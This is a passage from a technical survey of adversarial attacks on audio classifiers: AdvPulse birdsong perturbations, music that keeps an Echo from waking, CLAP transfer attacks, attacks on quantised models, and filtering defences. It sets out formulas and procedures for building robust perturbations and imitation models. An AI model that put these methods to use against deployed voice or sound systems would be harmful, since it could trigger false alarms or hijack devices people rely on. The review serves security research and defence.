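Attackers deal with all of this by a method called expectation over transformation, which researchers first developed for images. They simulate many possible situations and minimise the average loss over them. For a wanted label $t$, the version in *AdvPulse* is

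$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau,h,w}\Big[L\big(f(\hat{x}), t\big) + \alpha\,\|\delta\|_2 + \gamma\,\mathrm{dist}(\delta,\hat{\delta})\Big]$$

$$\hat{x} = x + B\big(\mathrm{Shift}(\delta,\tau)\big)\otimes h + w$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random draws, $x$ a recording of the spoken command, and $\mathrm{Shift}$ a function that delays the perturbation by $\tau$ samples. The filter $B$ keeps only 50 to 8,000 Hz, so the perturbation cannot depend on frequencies the hardware would lose. The room response $h$ comes from a set of 218 measured in real rooms, and the noise $w$ from a set of 92 recordings. The last two terms keep the perturbation quiet and make it resemble a chosen everyday sound $\hat{\delta}$, in this case birdsong.

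At each step the program randomly picks a delay, a room and a noise, computes the gradient for that combination and changes $\delta$ slightly. A change that helps in only one room tends to cancel out over many steps. The perturbation lasts half a second and the command one second, so the delay can take any of 8,001 values. The perturbation has to work at nearly all of them, so the attacker doesn't need to synchronise it with the command.

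The average also runs over recordings, which makes the perturbation universal, meaning that one sound works on many inputs. Earlier researchers had found universal perturbations for audio classifiers either by going through the clips in turn, adding a small push for each until it crossed the boundary to another label, or by minimising a single loss over a batch of clips. *AdvPulse* takes the second approach, with 80 recordings of each command. Universality also reduces the computation, which *A Survey of Threats* describes as prohibitive when the attacker has to average over thousands of room responses for every target.

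A perturbation that must work everywhere cannot exploit the details of any one situation, so it needs more freedom to differ from the sound it imitates. Li, Wu and colleagues measured how closely their perturbations matched the birdsong, and the ratio fell from 13.7 dB when they optimised for digital files to 6.0 dB when they added the filter, rooms and noise. These ratios are relative to the birdsong rather than the speech, so they cannot be compared with the signal-to-noise ratios of other attacks.

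### Half a second of birdsong against speech commands

*AdvPulse* attacked a small keyword spotter from Google's TensorFlow examples, the kind of model that phones and smart speakers run. The model recognized ten commands with a clean accuracy of 89.0 percent. The researchers computed 90 perturbations, one for each pair of a spoken command and a different target command, and mixed them into test recordings at delays one millisecond apart. The model gave the target label on 96.8 percent of these 900,000 digital mixtures. The success rate exceeded 90 percent for perturbations longer than 0.2 seconds.

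In the tests played through the air, one loudspeaker played recorded commands and another played the perturbation, which was 5 to 10 dB quieter than the speech in the indoor tests. The success rate in the table is the share of all attempts in which the model output the target command.

| Setting | Attacking loudspeaker | Background noise | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, first layout | 2.7 m away | 41.0 dB | 91.1% (205 of 225) |
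| Office, second layout | 2.6 m away | 41.0 dB | 92.0% (207 of 225) |
| Flat | 2.7 m away | 38.8 dB | 86.7% (195 of 225) |
| Parked car, engine off | car speakers | 35.9 dB | 100% (50 of 50) |
| Parked car, engine idling | car speakers | 42.8 dB | 98% (49 of 50) |
| Car at 30 to 40 mph | car speakers | 64.7 dB | 78% (39 of 50) |

The 225 attempts in each room consist of 15 recordings repeated 15 times each, so they are less varied than 225 different recordings would be. In a further test with live speech, four people spoke commands into a phone app while a laptop or a loudspeaker one metre away played the perturbation. The attack failed 3 times in 240.

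The attack worked less often when it was played more quietly or from farther away. With one person speaking at 60 to 62 dB, it always worked at 55 dB, worked 94 percent of the time at 50 dB, and 64 percent at 45 dB, which was only slightly above the noise of the room. In a separate test with the volume control fixed, it worked 100 percent of the time at 1 and 1.5 metres, 68 percent at 4.5 metres and 62 percent at 5 metres.

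This was a white-box attack, so the attacker needs the model's full weights. The attacker also needs to know which command the victim is about to say, because each perturbation turns one particular word into another. A stranger may have neither. Somebody who wants "stop" to become "go" can play the right sound repeatedly until the victim says "stop", but the tests do not cover what happens if the victim says another word, such as "left", while the sound is playing.

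### Music that keeps Alexa from waking

A year earlier, in *Adversarial Music*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2019) tried to make an Amazon Echo ignore its wake word without having the detector's weights. Amazon's researchers had published the detector's design, so the team built and trained its own version and computed the attack on that.

The perturbation was a piece of guitar-like music. A synthesiser imitated each plucked string by starting with a short burst of random values and repeatedly averaging neighbouring samples, so that the sound died away like a real string's. These steps are differentiable, so projected gradient descent could adjust the pitch and volume of every note to raise the detector's loss. The team averaged over simulated rooms here too, and passed both voice and music through them. It also penalised any part of the music that the voice would not mask for a human listener.

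With the music playing, the Echo's recall, the share of wake words it answered, fell from 92 to 10 percent in 100 trials. The headline figure, the F1 score, fell from 92.5 to 11.0 percent. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of wake-ups that were justified. The F1 result is harder to trust because the reported precision of 0.11 implies about eight false wake-ups for each true one, yet the paper describes false positives as relatively uncommon.

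Distance also mattered here. The voice measured 70 dB at the Echo in a very quiet home. When the attack music played at the same level from 1.4 metres away, the Echo answered none of 90 attempts. With the music 2.3 metres away it answered 14 of 90, and when the music dropped to 40 dB it answered 39. It answered 89 of 90 when ordinary guitar music played at 70 dB from 2.3 metres, so loudness alone does not explain the result. The attack stopped working when the team left the simulated rooms out of the computation. It also failed every time the music began one second after the wake word, so the attacker has to keep the music playing.

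The attack's music is as loud as a speaking voice, so people nearby can hear it even if they don't suspect an attack. Amazon has changed its devices since 2019, and it is unclear whether the attack would work on a current Echo.

### Newer airborne tests

Recent tests on speech systems also show a strong attack surviving under favorable conditions. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports an attack on full speech transcription in which a loudspeaker played the altered speech indoors and smartphones facing it recorded the result. The word error rate was 78.23 percent, against 7.45 percent for unaltered speech played and recorded in the same way, so playback itself caused little of the damage. The volume stayed fixed, and the paper leaves different rooms, distances and noise levels for later work.

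Other researchers control the conditions even more tightly. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) describes a collection of attacks on speaker-recognition models, played through three loudspeakers costing about $50 to $300 and recorded on three devices. The researchers made every recording in a soundproof studio with the microphone 0.3 metres from the loudspeaker, because there were already many combinations of attack, loudspeaker and microphone. Results at that distance in a silent room are weak evidence of how the attacks would work against a smart speaker in a kitchen.

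*A Survey of Threats* proposes a much harder test for attacks on voice authentication, requiring them to succeed more than 80 percent of the time in rooms where echoes take 200 to 800 milliseconds to die away. *AdvPulse* exceeded 80 percent, but only against a ten-word classifier in two rooms, an office and a flat. Wang and colleagues also find that researchers test transfer between rooms and devices inconsistently. The smart-home study by Jabbeen and colleagues, which the next section discusses, is one of the few to vary both room and delay on small hardware.

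### Why an attack carries over to another model

Transfer would be surprising if each model made its own private mistakes. However, models for the same task often learn from the same collections and use similar spectrograms, so their gradients partly agree, and partial agreement is enough. In the simple scorer described earlier, a perturbation that matched the sign of every weight shifted the score by 0.16. Suppose the attacker has a different scorer whose signs agree with the target's on only 60 percent of the samples. The shift is then

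$$0.16 \times (0.6 - 0.4) = 0.032,$$

which is a fifth of the white-box effect but still about 25 times that of random noise.

Real attacks often transfer worse than this, because running many optimisation steps against one model also exploits quirks that no other model shares. Attackers usually counter this by minimising the average loss over an ensemble of several models, just as they average over rooms, which favours changes that work on all of them. The music attack did not use an ensemble, but the attackers knew the target's design and could imitate it closely.

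Attacks transfer much more easily between systems that share an encoder. Many developers take a large public network that turns sound into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and train only a small final stage on top. The system is then $f(x) = g(E(x))$, where $E$ is the public encoder and $g$ is the developer's own part. If an attacker finds a sound $x'$ whose embedding nearly equals that of a gunshot, $g$ receives nearly the same input as it would for a gunshot, so the attacker doesn't need to see $g$. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) applies this idea to large audio language models with a single universal perturbation.

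### Attacking systems through CLAP

The November 2026 study by Torp and colleagues is the fullest test of this risk for environmental sounds. Because CLAP gives a sound and its written description similar embeddings, a developer can classify a clip by finding the label whose text embedding is closest to the clip's. The attacker in this study only suspects that a system uses CLAP, never queries that system, and does not know its task, design, weights or training data. The attacker may want to trigger a false gunshot alarm or get a real scream past a moderation system.

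The perturbation attack suits an attacker who must keep a particular recording. It runs 1,000 steps against the four public CLAP models with ε = 0.0025, pushing the recording's embedding away from the true class and towards the average embedding of the target class. At every step it randomly switches off parts of the networks, so that the perturbation depends less on the quirks of any one of them. The average signal-to-noise ratio was about 32 dB on ESC-50 and 28 dB on UrbanSound8K.

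The other attack, which generates new sounds such as meows, builds each one by removing noise in many small steps, and at each step steers it towards a higher value of

$$J(x) = \sum_{m} w_m \log \frac{e^{\tau s_{m,t}(x)}}{\sum_{c} e^{\tau s_{m,c}(x)}}$$

Here $s_{m,c}(x)$ is the similarity that CLAP model $m$ computes between the sound and the name of class $c$, $t$ is the target class, $w_m$ weights the four models equally, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the score favours the best match. The score is the logarithm of the probability that CLAP assigns to the target class, averaged over the models.

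The table shows the share of all attacked sounds that received the label the attacker wanted, for one of the attacked models and three systems the attacker never used.

| System | Relation to the attacked models | ESC-50, perturbed | ESC-50, generated | UrbanSound8K, perturbed | UrbanSound8K, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-CLAP | one of the four | 89.8% | 86.4% | 83.9% | 78.9% |
| Audio Flamingo 1 | reuses a CLAP encoder unchanged | 26.5% | 45.4% | 28.8% | 35.6% |
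| Pengi | retrains a CLAP encoder | 14.3% | 31.8% | 19.9% | 27.8% |
| Audio Flamingo 2 | own CLAP-style encoder, no shared weights | 3.3% | 8.2% | 13.1% | 31.1% |

The result for Audio Flamingo 2 is the most notable, because none of its weights come from the attacked models. It gave the wanted label to only 1.6 percent of the sounds generated without steering on ESC-50 and 5.6 percent on UrbanSound8K, so the steering had an effect. The UrbanSound8K sample appears small, since 31.1 percent corresponds to 28 of 90 sounds.

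The untargeted figures look more dramatic but deserve more caution. Of the ESC-50 sounds that Audio Flamingo 2 had labelled correctly, the generated attack changed the labels of 69.2 percent and the perturbation 18.3 percent, but the two percentages have different denominators. The first counts only sounds whose unsteered generated version the model recognised. It recognised 18 percent of the unsteered versions, compared with 49 percent of real recordings, so the generator's output was already hard for it before any attack.

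Torp and colleagues do not know why generated sounds transfer farther. They suggest that searching all possible meows can find one that misleads several related encoders, while searching near a single recording finds flaws in particular models. A simpler explanation is that the chosen meows contain sharp, gunshot-like features that any system, and perhaps any listener, would pick up. A listening study would help distinguish between these explanations.

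Ordinary adaptation does not remove the problem. When the team trained five copies of LAION-CLAP for another 20 rounds on a different collection, targeted success with generated sounds fell only from 86.4 to 82.1 percent. Resampling to 8 kHz, which discards everything above 4 kHz, left the success rate at roughly 74 percent on both collections, and perturbations lost more of their effect. That test also used LAION-CLAP, one of the attacked models, so it shows that the sounds survive signal damage but does not measure transfer. A later section covers whether filters can defend against an attacker who expects them.

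The team played the sounds through one speaker from a pair that sells for about $250. They recorded on a busy Friday evening in Hollywood and inside a parked car with the engine off, using a professional microphone and an iPhone 16 Pro, with the microphone always 18 inches (46 cm) directly in front of the speaker. Audio Flamingo 2 gave the target label to 18 to 19 percent of the generated sounds after they were played outdoors and re-recorded on the phone. For phone recordings of the perturbed sounds, the rate was between 1.25 and 11.8 percent.

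If the 18 to 19 percent success rate is compared with the 31.1 percent for UrbanSound8K files, playback removed about two fifths of the successes. If it is compared with the 8.2 percent for ESC-50 files, the rate rose, which playback losses cannot explain. Small samples might explain the rise, or the re-recording itself may push sounds towards certain labels. Playing the unsteered sounds through the same speaker would show which. About four in five attempts failed, so the attack can cause occasional false alarms but cannot reliably control a detector.

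All the targets were research systems much bigger than most on-device classifiers, and most of them connect a large encoder to a language model that writes captions or answers questions. A 27-kilobyte keyword spotter trained from scratch on labelled clips contains no CLAP encoder, so it does not inherit CLAP's weaknesses this way. The risk is greater for a phone or hub that runs CLAP itself or sends its audio to a server that does. A small model trained to imitate CLAP's outputs might inherit the weaknesses, but the study did not test one. It also did not test speech-specific systems or encoders unrelated to CLAP.

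### An attacker who holds only the first layers

Some systems split a network between device and cloud. The device runs the first layers and sends their output to a server, which runs the rest and may never return the label. An attacker who takes the device apart gets only those first layers. Rossolini, Baldi and colleagues (2024) asked whether they are enough to build universal adversarial attacks in *Edge-Only Universal Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Learning*.

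The attacker collects a small set of examples, such as 50 of a chosen class and some of anything else. For each available layer, the attacker trains a small classifier on the layer's output to tell the chosen class from the rest. The attacker then computes one universal perturbation that makes these classifiers label every input as the chosen class, in the hope that it will also cause errors in the hidden layers. It usually did, even when the device held only a few layers, and for some chosen classes the damage was close to that of an attack on the complete model. The attack was better at causing errors than at forcing the chosen class, because the hidden layers often led to some other class. A 2026 journal version by Rossolini and colleagues adds an untargeted form and compares the method with black-box attacks.

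All these tests used ImageNet photographs, so the attack remains a plausible but unmeasured threat to sound classifiers. It also does not apply to a classifier that runs entirely on the device, since an attacker who opens the device can copy the whole model.

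## What shrinking a model for a small device does to its robustness

Most of the attacks described so far were tested on full-size networks, but a watch or a door sensor runs a smaller version. To shrink a network, developers store its numbers less precisely, split its large layers into smaller ones, or remove weights. Huckelberry and colleagues noted in a 2024 survey that little was known about how such compression affects robustness. Experiments from before and after that survey, mostly on images, gave conflicting results.

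### Eight bits instead of 32

Training software usually stores each weight in 32 bits. The keyword spotter in *Implementing Keyword Spotting on the MCXN947 Microcontroller with Integrated NPU* (2025) has 27,649 parameters, which take 108 KB at that precision and would take about 27 KB at 8 bits. According to the review *Advances in Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting* (2025), 8-bit keyword spotters are nearly as accurate as full-precision ones, while 4-bit models save up to 80 percent of the memory but are moderately less accurate.

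Suppose the weights of one layer lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the chip stores each as a whole number from −127 to 127. Each step is then 0.5/127, or about 0.0039. A weight of 0.1234 equals about 31.3 steps, so the device stores 31 and computes with 0.1220. The rounding error is 0.0014, and it can never exceed half a step.

The device usually rounds activations too, which are the values that pass from one layer to the next. For a value $x$ between 0 and 1 and $n$ bits, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, give the rule

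$$Q(x,n) = \frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^n-1)\,x\big)}{2^n-1}.$$

Quantisation rounds a network's numbers to evenly spaced values. The gap between neighbouring values is 1/255 of their range at 8 bits and 1/15 at 4 bits. Developers can round a finished network, which is called post-training quantisation, or simulate the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it.

Low-rank factorisation replaces a layer's table of weights with the product of two thinner tables and a short list of scaling factors. A 256 × 128 layer has 32,768 weights, but at rank 16 it needs only 16 × (256 + 128 + 1) = 6,160 numbers. Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero, which saves memory if the device can skip the zeros.

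### Absorbing a perturbation or hiding the gradient

Rounding can remove a small perturbation or enlarge it. At 8 bits, 0.301 and 0.302 both round to 77 steps, so a change of 0.001 disappears. But 0.303 rounds to 77 steps and 0.304 to 78, so the same change grows to 0.0039, almost four times its original size.

Rounding to 8-bit steps erases some small changes and enlarges others, and over many values the two effects roughly cancel. If the values are spread evenly between steps, a change of about a quarter of a step moves about one in four of them to the next step, and each of those moves almost four times as far as it would without rounding. An attack that adds up thousands of small aligned changes therefore loses little on average. However, a change of less than half a step always disappears if the value starts exactly on a step, as the pixels of an ordinary 8-bit image do when the network's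 input uses the same steps. Audio samples normally have 16 bits, so they fall between the 8-bit steps and give an attacker more chances to push a value to the next step.

Rounding also interferes with the computation of attacks. The rounding function is a series of flat steps, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. Backpropagation through it returns zeros, which leaves FGSM and PGD with no direction to follow. This is a form of gradient masking, in which an attack fails because its gradient is useless, even though a damaging perturbation may exist nearby. An attacker can get around this with a straight-through estimator, which ignores the rounding on the backward pass, or by computing the perturbation on a 32-bit copy of the model and transferring it. If the transferred attack does more damage than the direct one, the direct attack was failing because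 of how it was computed.

There is some evidence against a simple link between a model's size and its robustness. A compressed network might be expected to cope less well with unusual inputs because it has less capacity. However, *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) reports that size mattered little among four models that clean up speech, and that the only protection came from gradients that were hard to use in an attack. Those models output audio rather than labels, so the finding may not apply to sound classifiers.

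### The 2020 tests on compressed audio models

Bhattacharya, Manousakas and colleagues at Samsung and Cambridge believed their 2020 paper, *Countering Acoustic Adversarial Attacks in Microphone-equipped Smart Home Devices*, was the first study of attacks on compressed audio models. They used Speech Commands, with ten target words and a class for everything else, and recordings of 19 ambient scenes, such as buses, cafés and busy streets, cut into three-second clips. Some of the networks took the raw waveform as input and others a log-mel spectrogram. Before compression, the networks ranged from 1.8 to 33.3 MB, far larger than the keyword spotters that fit on a microcontroller.

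For the low-rank versions, the team used rank 16 in the fully connected layers and rank 64 in the convolutional ones, which reduced accuracy by less than 2 percent of its original value. The team then attacked both versions with FGSM and with 20 steps of PGD, at ε from 0.001 to 0.05. Low-rank compression did not protect the models, and error rates, meaning the share of all clips that a model mislabelled, rose as high as 100 percent.

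The team tested whether perturbations transfer by computing them on one speech-command network and applying them to another, at ε = 0.1. The table shows the error rates under PGD.

| Attack computed on | Waveform network | Spectrogram network | Small spectrogram network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform network | 100.0% | 97.0% | 92.8% |
| Spectrogram network | 84.6% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| Small spectrogram network | 64.6% | 91.0% | 100.0% |

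The paper calls this almost perfect transfer, which is fair for the two spectrogram networks. The weakest result, 64.6 percent, is lower than the 82.2 percent that FGSM achieved between the same two networks. This is consistent with how attacks that take many optimisation steps tend to exploit quirks of the source model. The perturbation budget of ε = 0.1 was also very large. A perturbation that uses all of it is as strong as speech at a level of 0.1, so random noise at that volume would also cause some of the errors. The three networks were designed separately, so the result is weak evidence about transfer between a full-precision network and its own 8-bit copy.

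The team also delayed the perturbation by up to 500 milliseconds, half the length of a command. PGD perturbations kept more of their effect than FGSM ones at both budgets the team tried, 0.01 and 0.1. Unlike *AdvPulse*, neither attack averaged over possible delays when computing the perturbation.

The quantisation test was much narrower, covering one network (the waveform model for speech commands after low-rank compression) and one budget, ε = 0.001. The team rounded weights and activations after training, with a separate scale for each layer, and did not retrain. The 16-bit version behaved like the 32-bit one under both attacks, while the 8-bit and 4-bit versions made more errors. The researchers suggest the lower precision reduced the model's capacity, but they did not test this. Error under attack also includes mistakes the model would make on clean clips, and rounding to 4 bits without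 retraining can add many of those.

### A defence built into the compression

The same team tried to make compression protective with a method called noisy factorisation, which adds random noise to the scaling factors of the low-rank layers after every training step. The training loss combines ordinary classification error with two penalties, one for disagreement between different noisy copies of the network and one for changes in the network's answer under an FGSM or PGD perturbation. At run time the device averages the answers of several noisy copies. About three copies were enough for good accuracy, and they need little extra memory because only their scaling factors differ, but the device still has to run the network about three times.

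This defence did better against FGSM than the three it was compared with, but its benefit against PGD shrank as ε grew. It relies partly on noise to make the gradient hard to estimate, which an attacker can counter by averaging gradients over many noisy copies, much as *AdvPulse* averaged over rooms.

The researchers then tested the attacks in a medium-sized room. One loudspeaker played 128 recordings of "stop", "off" and "no", and another played perturbations at a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 dB. Two microphones of different quality recorded the mixture. The table gives error rates for the waveform network with the better microphone. "Near" means next to the microphones and "far" means across the room.

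| Command speaker | Attack speaker | Ordinary: no attack | Ordinary: FGSM | Ordinary: black-box | Noisy low-rank: no attack | Noisy low-rank: FGSM | Noisy low-rank: black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near | far | 9.2% | 25.0% | 14.1% | 9.7% | 26.6% | 12.5% |
| far | far | 35.2% | 79.7% | 60.2% | 33.0% | 72.7% | 39.1% |
| near | near | 9.2% | 59.4% | 62.5% | 9.7% | 60.2% | 46.9% |
| far | near | 35.2% | 92.2% | 83.6% | 33.0% | 76.6% | 94.5% |

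The black-box attack estimated gradients from the model's output probabilities and used 2,560 queries per clip. Distance caused many errors even without an attack. With the cheaper microphone, the ordinary waveform network got 61.6 percent of far commands wrong, and the noisy low-rank version got 30.2 percent wrong. Under attack, the defence lowered the error in five of the table's eight comparisons and raised it in three. The experiment changed both the compression and the training, so it cannot show the effect of compression alone.

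Forcing a particular word was harder. The attacker wanted "go" for "stop", "on" for "off" and "yes" for "no". The highest success rate across both microphones and all the networks was 33.6 percent (43 of 128 clips), with the attack loudspeaker near the microphone and the commands played from across the room. With the positions reversed, no targeted attack succeeded on more than about 4 percent of clips.

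### Small networks that seemed to resist

Four years later, Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about 8-bit models. They tested three image classifiers small enough for microcontrollers. One sorted CIFAR-10 pictures into ten kinds of object, another detected whether a person was present, and the third recognised coffee-plant diseases. The benchmark they drew on also contains sound tasks, but they left those out because people can see what an attack does to an image.

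Costa and Pinto rounded the weights and activations to 16 or 8 bits after training, following the rules of TensorFlow Lite Micro, a common toolkit for microcontrollers. Six of their ten attacks need gradients. They ran these only on the 32-bit networks, then transferred the perturbed images to the rounded versions. The other four attacks need only the model's outputs. They ran these directly on every version and also used them for transfer. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy was between 87.5 and 88.3 percent.

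| Attack | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square attack, direct | 6.1% | 16.4% | 82.3% |
| Square attack, transferred | 6.1% | 37.4% | 29.9% |
| ZOO, direct | 24.7% | 72.0% | 87.5% |
| ZOO, transferred | 24.7% | 31.3% | 39.6% |
| DeepFool, transferred | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, transferred | 0.0% | 0.3% | 5.6% |
| AutoAttack, transferred | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% |

The square attack tries random square patches and keeps those that help, ZOO estimates a gradient from small changes in the scores, and DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted label. AutoAttack combines four methods. The square and Carlini-Wagner rows refer to the versions that limit how much any single input value can change.

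The 8-bit network held up well under direct attack, and ZOO did not lower its accuracy at all. But perturbations computed on the 32-bit network and then applied to the 8-bit one did far more damage, which is the sign of gradient masking described above. Costa and Pinto also diagnosed gradient masking. They estimated gradients by making small changes to the input and found that 88 percent of the values were zero at 8 bits, compared with 70 percent at 32 bits.

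They also concluded that rounding moves images farther from the nearest wrong label. One reason was that the Boundary attack, which uses only the final label, needed a perturbation about seven times as large to defeat the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network as to defeat the unrounded one (1.38 against 0.19 in total size). But the table also shows that the 8-bit network misclassified nearly all the transferred Carlini-Wagner images, whose average total change was only 0.26. Wrong labels were therefore much closer than the Boundary attack's result implied. Some of the difference may be real, but most of the apparent distance came from a search that worked badly on a rounded network.

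### Attacking a copy without the rounding

Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, used this weakness in a two-step attack on 8-bit networks. They assume an attacker who has the device for a while, can replace the camera's signals with others, and sees only the label. The attacker sends 50,000 unlabelled images, records the answers and trains a larger 32-bit network to imitate them. This copy has usable gradients, so the attacker runs FGSM or PGD on it and uses the resulting images against the device.

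Collecting the 50,000 answers took 0.5 to 3.4 hours, depending on the chip. The copies agreed with the target on 79 to 84 percent of images. At ε = 8/255, PGD lowered the accuracy of an 8-bit CIFAR-10 network from 85.3 to 38.0 percent, and FGSM lowered it to 50.0 percent. The person-detection network lost only 10 to 13 percentage points of accuracy.

The same PGD attack lowered the 32-bit CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 84.8 to 40.2 percent, almost as far as it lowered the quantised network's. This casts doubt on the paper's claim that the attack exploits a weakness specific to quantised hardware. The main difference is that the direct attacks it is compared with work much better on 32-bit networks. The figures for those attacks come from Costa and Pinto, and the most similar one, the square attack with a limit on the largest change, used about a third of the budget. The PGD attack is useful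 because it avoids broken gradients, and it would probably work on any small network that outputs only a label.

None of these studies tried it on a sound classifier. The genetic attack on keyword spotters described earlier could use 50,000 queries on a single recording, while here the same number produces a copy of the model that can be used to attack any number of later clips. The attacker would also need 50,000 recordings similar to the training data, which public collections such as Speech Commands could supply.

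### Why the studies disagree

*AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026), a study of brain-wave signals, comes closest to testing rounding alone on something like audio. Rehman and Shafique trained two small networks to recognise which movement a person was imagining, then rounded them to 8 bits in a simulation that let gradients through. At ε = 0.005, one network's accuracy under PGD was 22.8 percent at 32 bits and 22.6 percent after rounding. Attacks also transferred almost perfectly in both directions between the two versions. Pruning half the weights did not improve robustness either, although it made transfer slightly weaker. Pruning 70 percent gave the highest accuracy under attack, 24.0 percent, but clean accuracy fell to 26.0 percent, about chance level for four classes.

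On a Jetson Orin Nano, a board much more powerful than a microcontroller, the rounded models' predictions matched the simulation's 95 to 98 percent of the time.

| Study | Data | Quantisation | Attacks on the quantised model | Finding at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharya, Manousakas and colleagues | Speech commands | After training, on a network already factorised | FGSM and PGD, ε = 0.001 | More errors than at 32 bits |
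| Costa and Pinto | Three image sets | After training, TensorFlow Lite Micro rules | Output-only attacks, plus transfer from 32 bits | Resists some attacks, fails against others |
| Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues | Two image sets | 8-bit microcontroller models | FGSM and PGD on an imitation, ε = 8/255 | About as weak as at 32 bits |
| Rehman and Shafique | Brain waves | Simulated, after or during training | FGSM and PGD through the rounding | No difference |

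Perturbation size explains much of why some attacks survive rounding. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so DeepFool's average total change of 0.08 works out at roughly 0.0014 per value, less than half an 8-bit step, and rounding would erase most of it. The Carlini-Wagner perturbation survived, averaging about 0.0047 per value, which is more than a whole step. The 2026 attack allowed changes of eight steps, too large for rounding to remove. Rounding therefore protects against faint perturbations, but an attacker can overcome it with a slightly larger change.

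The 2020 audio result is harder to explain. If that network's input ranged from −1 to 1, ε = 0.001 was only about an eighth of an 8-bit step, yet rounding did not help. The audio samples fell between steps, so many small changes could still alter the rounded values. That would explain why rounding did not protect the network, but not why errors increased. Rounding a network that had already lost parameters may have reduced its clean accuracy. The result covers one network and one perturbation budget, so it is weak evidence that 8-bit sound classifiers are generally more fragile.

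The effect of shrinking a model can also reverse from one dataset to another. *ARBiBench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested networks rounded to a single bit on two image datasets and found opposite effects on white-box robustness. For sound, *Defensive Tensorization* (2021) reports attacks on one-bit networks trained on Speech Commands, but only with FGSM, which is a poor test of a model whose gradients may be unusable.

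Most of the apparent robustness at 8 bits comes from broken gradients, and the rest comes from rounding away perturbations that were barely large enough to work. Some researchers have tried to use the rounding effect as a defence. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) switched full speech-transcription models at random between one 32-bit and two 16-bit floating-point formats. Perturbations computed for one format often failed in another. In one test, 83 of 100 attacks that had produced the exact target sentence at 32 bits no longer did so in one of the 16-bit formats, although about three quarters of the attacker's words still appeared in the transcript.

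The team then computed attacks against all three formats at once, and every one succeeded. On German speech, the signal-to-noise ratio was only 1 to 2.4 dB worse than with ordinary attacks. Many of the smallest devices could not use the defence in any case, because accelerators such as Google's Coral Edge TPU run only quantised networks.

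## Filtering the input on the device

Rounding a network's numbers gives little protection against an attacker who makes the perturbation slightly larger. A device can also filter the sound between the microphone and the classifier. Filters appeal to developers because they can add one to a product already on sale without changing the network. The idea is that a perturbation depends on the exact values of thousands of samples, while people can recognise the word "stop" even on a bad telephone line. A mild distortion should therefore destroy the perturbation but leave the word recognisable.

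Some filters repair the sound, and the device acts on the label the classifier gives the filtered clip. Others only flag possible attacks. The device classifies the clip with and without the filter and treats a disagreement as a sign of attack, since mild distortion should rarely change the label of an ordinary recording. The right response to a flagged clip depends on the attacker's goal. Refusing the command works well if the attacker wanted a smart lock to classify the clip as "open". But if a burglar wants a sensor to miss breaking glass, discarding flagged clips lets the attack succeed.

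### What each filter removes

Resampling to a lower rate discards high frequencies. *WaveGuard* (2021), a study of filters for full speech transcription, lowers the rate from 16 to 6 kHz, which removes everything above 3 kHz, and then interpolates back to 16 kHz. A low-pass filter removes high frequencies without changing the sampling rate. Both methods work only if the perturbation needs those frequencies. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) describes perturbations against speech transcription that still worked after resampling to 14, 12 and 10 kHz. CLAP also still classifies the generated meows as gunshots after resampling.

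Quantisation can apply to the sound as well as to the network. With 6 bits per sample, as in *WaveGuard*, each sample takes one of 64 values. If those values are evenly spaced, they are 1,024 steps apart on the 16-bit scale. The perturbations that fooled the unprotected transcription system changed samples by at most 81 steps on average, so most samples still round to the same value. The few pushed across a rounding boundary change by the full 1,024 steps, as happens inside a quantised network.

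MP3 compression drops or coarsely rounds fine detail in the sound. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested MP3 at 64 kbps, a 6 kHz low-pass filter, added noise, 8-bit quantisation and resampling to 12 kHz on speech translation. These weakened the attacks but did not fully restore the meaning of the original speech. Neural audio codecs, which compress sound with a trained network, have done better against attackers who did not expect them. One codec, EnCodec, stopped almost every attack on an audio language model in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), while noise-reduction software mostly failed on the original attack files. According to the same study, attackers who know about the codec could design around it. Bhattacharya and colleagues have already shown how to compute an attack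 inside a codec's compressed representation, a method such an attacker would need.

A more drastic filter rebuilds the audio from a mel spectrogram. The device computes the energy in each frequency band, discards the phase (the position of each wave within its cycle) and estimates a new waveform from the band energies. This can change a classifier's answer even though most sound classifiers compute a mel spectrogram themselves. *WaveGuard* attributes the change to errors in estimating the magnitudes and phases, which are large enough to give the rebuilt audio a different mel spectrogram from the original.

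Linear predictive coding (LPC) compresses speech with a simple model of the human vocal tract. It predicts each sample from the $p$ samples before it:

$$x(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{p} a_k\, x(n-k) + e(n)$$

The device finds the coefficients $a_k$ that minimize the remainder $e(n)$, keeps them, and replaces the remainder with random noise. *WaveGuard* uses 20 coefficients for each 25-millisecond window of 400 samples. A perturbation has to change the coefficients to survive, and these roughly describe the shape of the speaker's mouth. The model suits speech but probably suits breaking glass or a passing lorry much less well, which would limit its use in a sound event detector.

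Psychoacoustic filtering removes what people cannot hear. A loud tone hides quieter tones at nearby frequencies, and a loud sound hides faint ones for a few hundred milliseconds afterwards. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *DOMPTEUR*, used these effects to compute a hearing threshold $H$ for every time $n$ and frequency $k$, and kept only the cells of the spectrogram $S$ that exceed it:

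$$M(n,k) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } S(n,k) \le H(n,k) + \Phi \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

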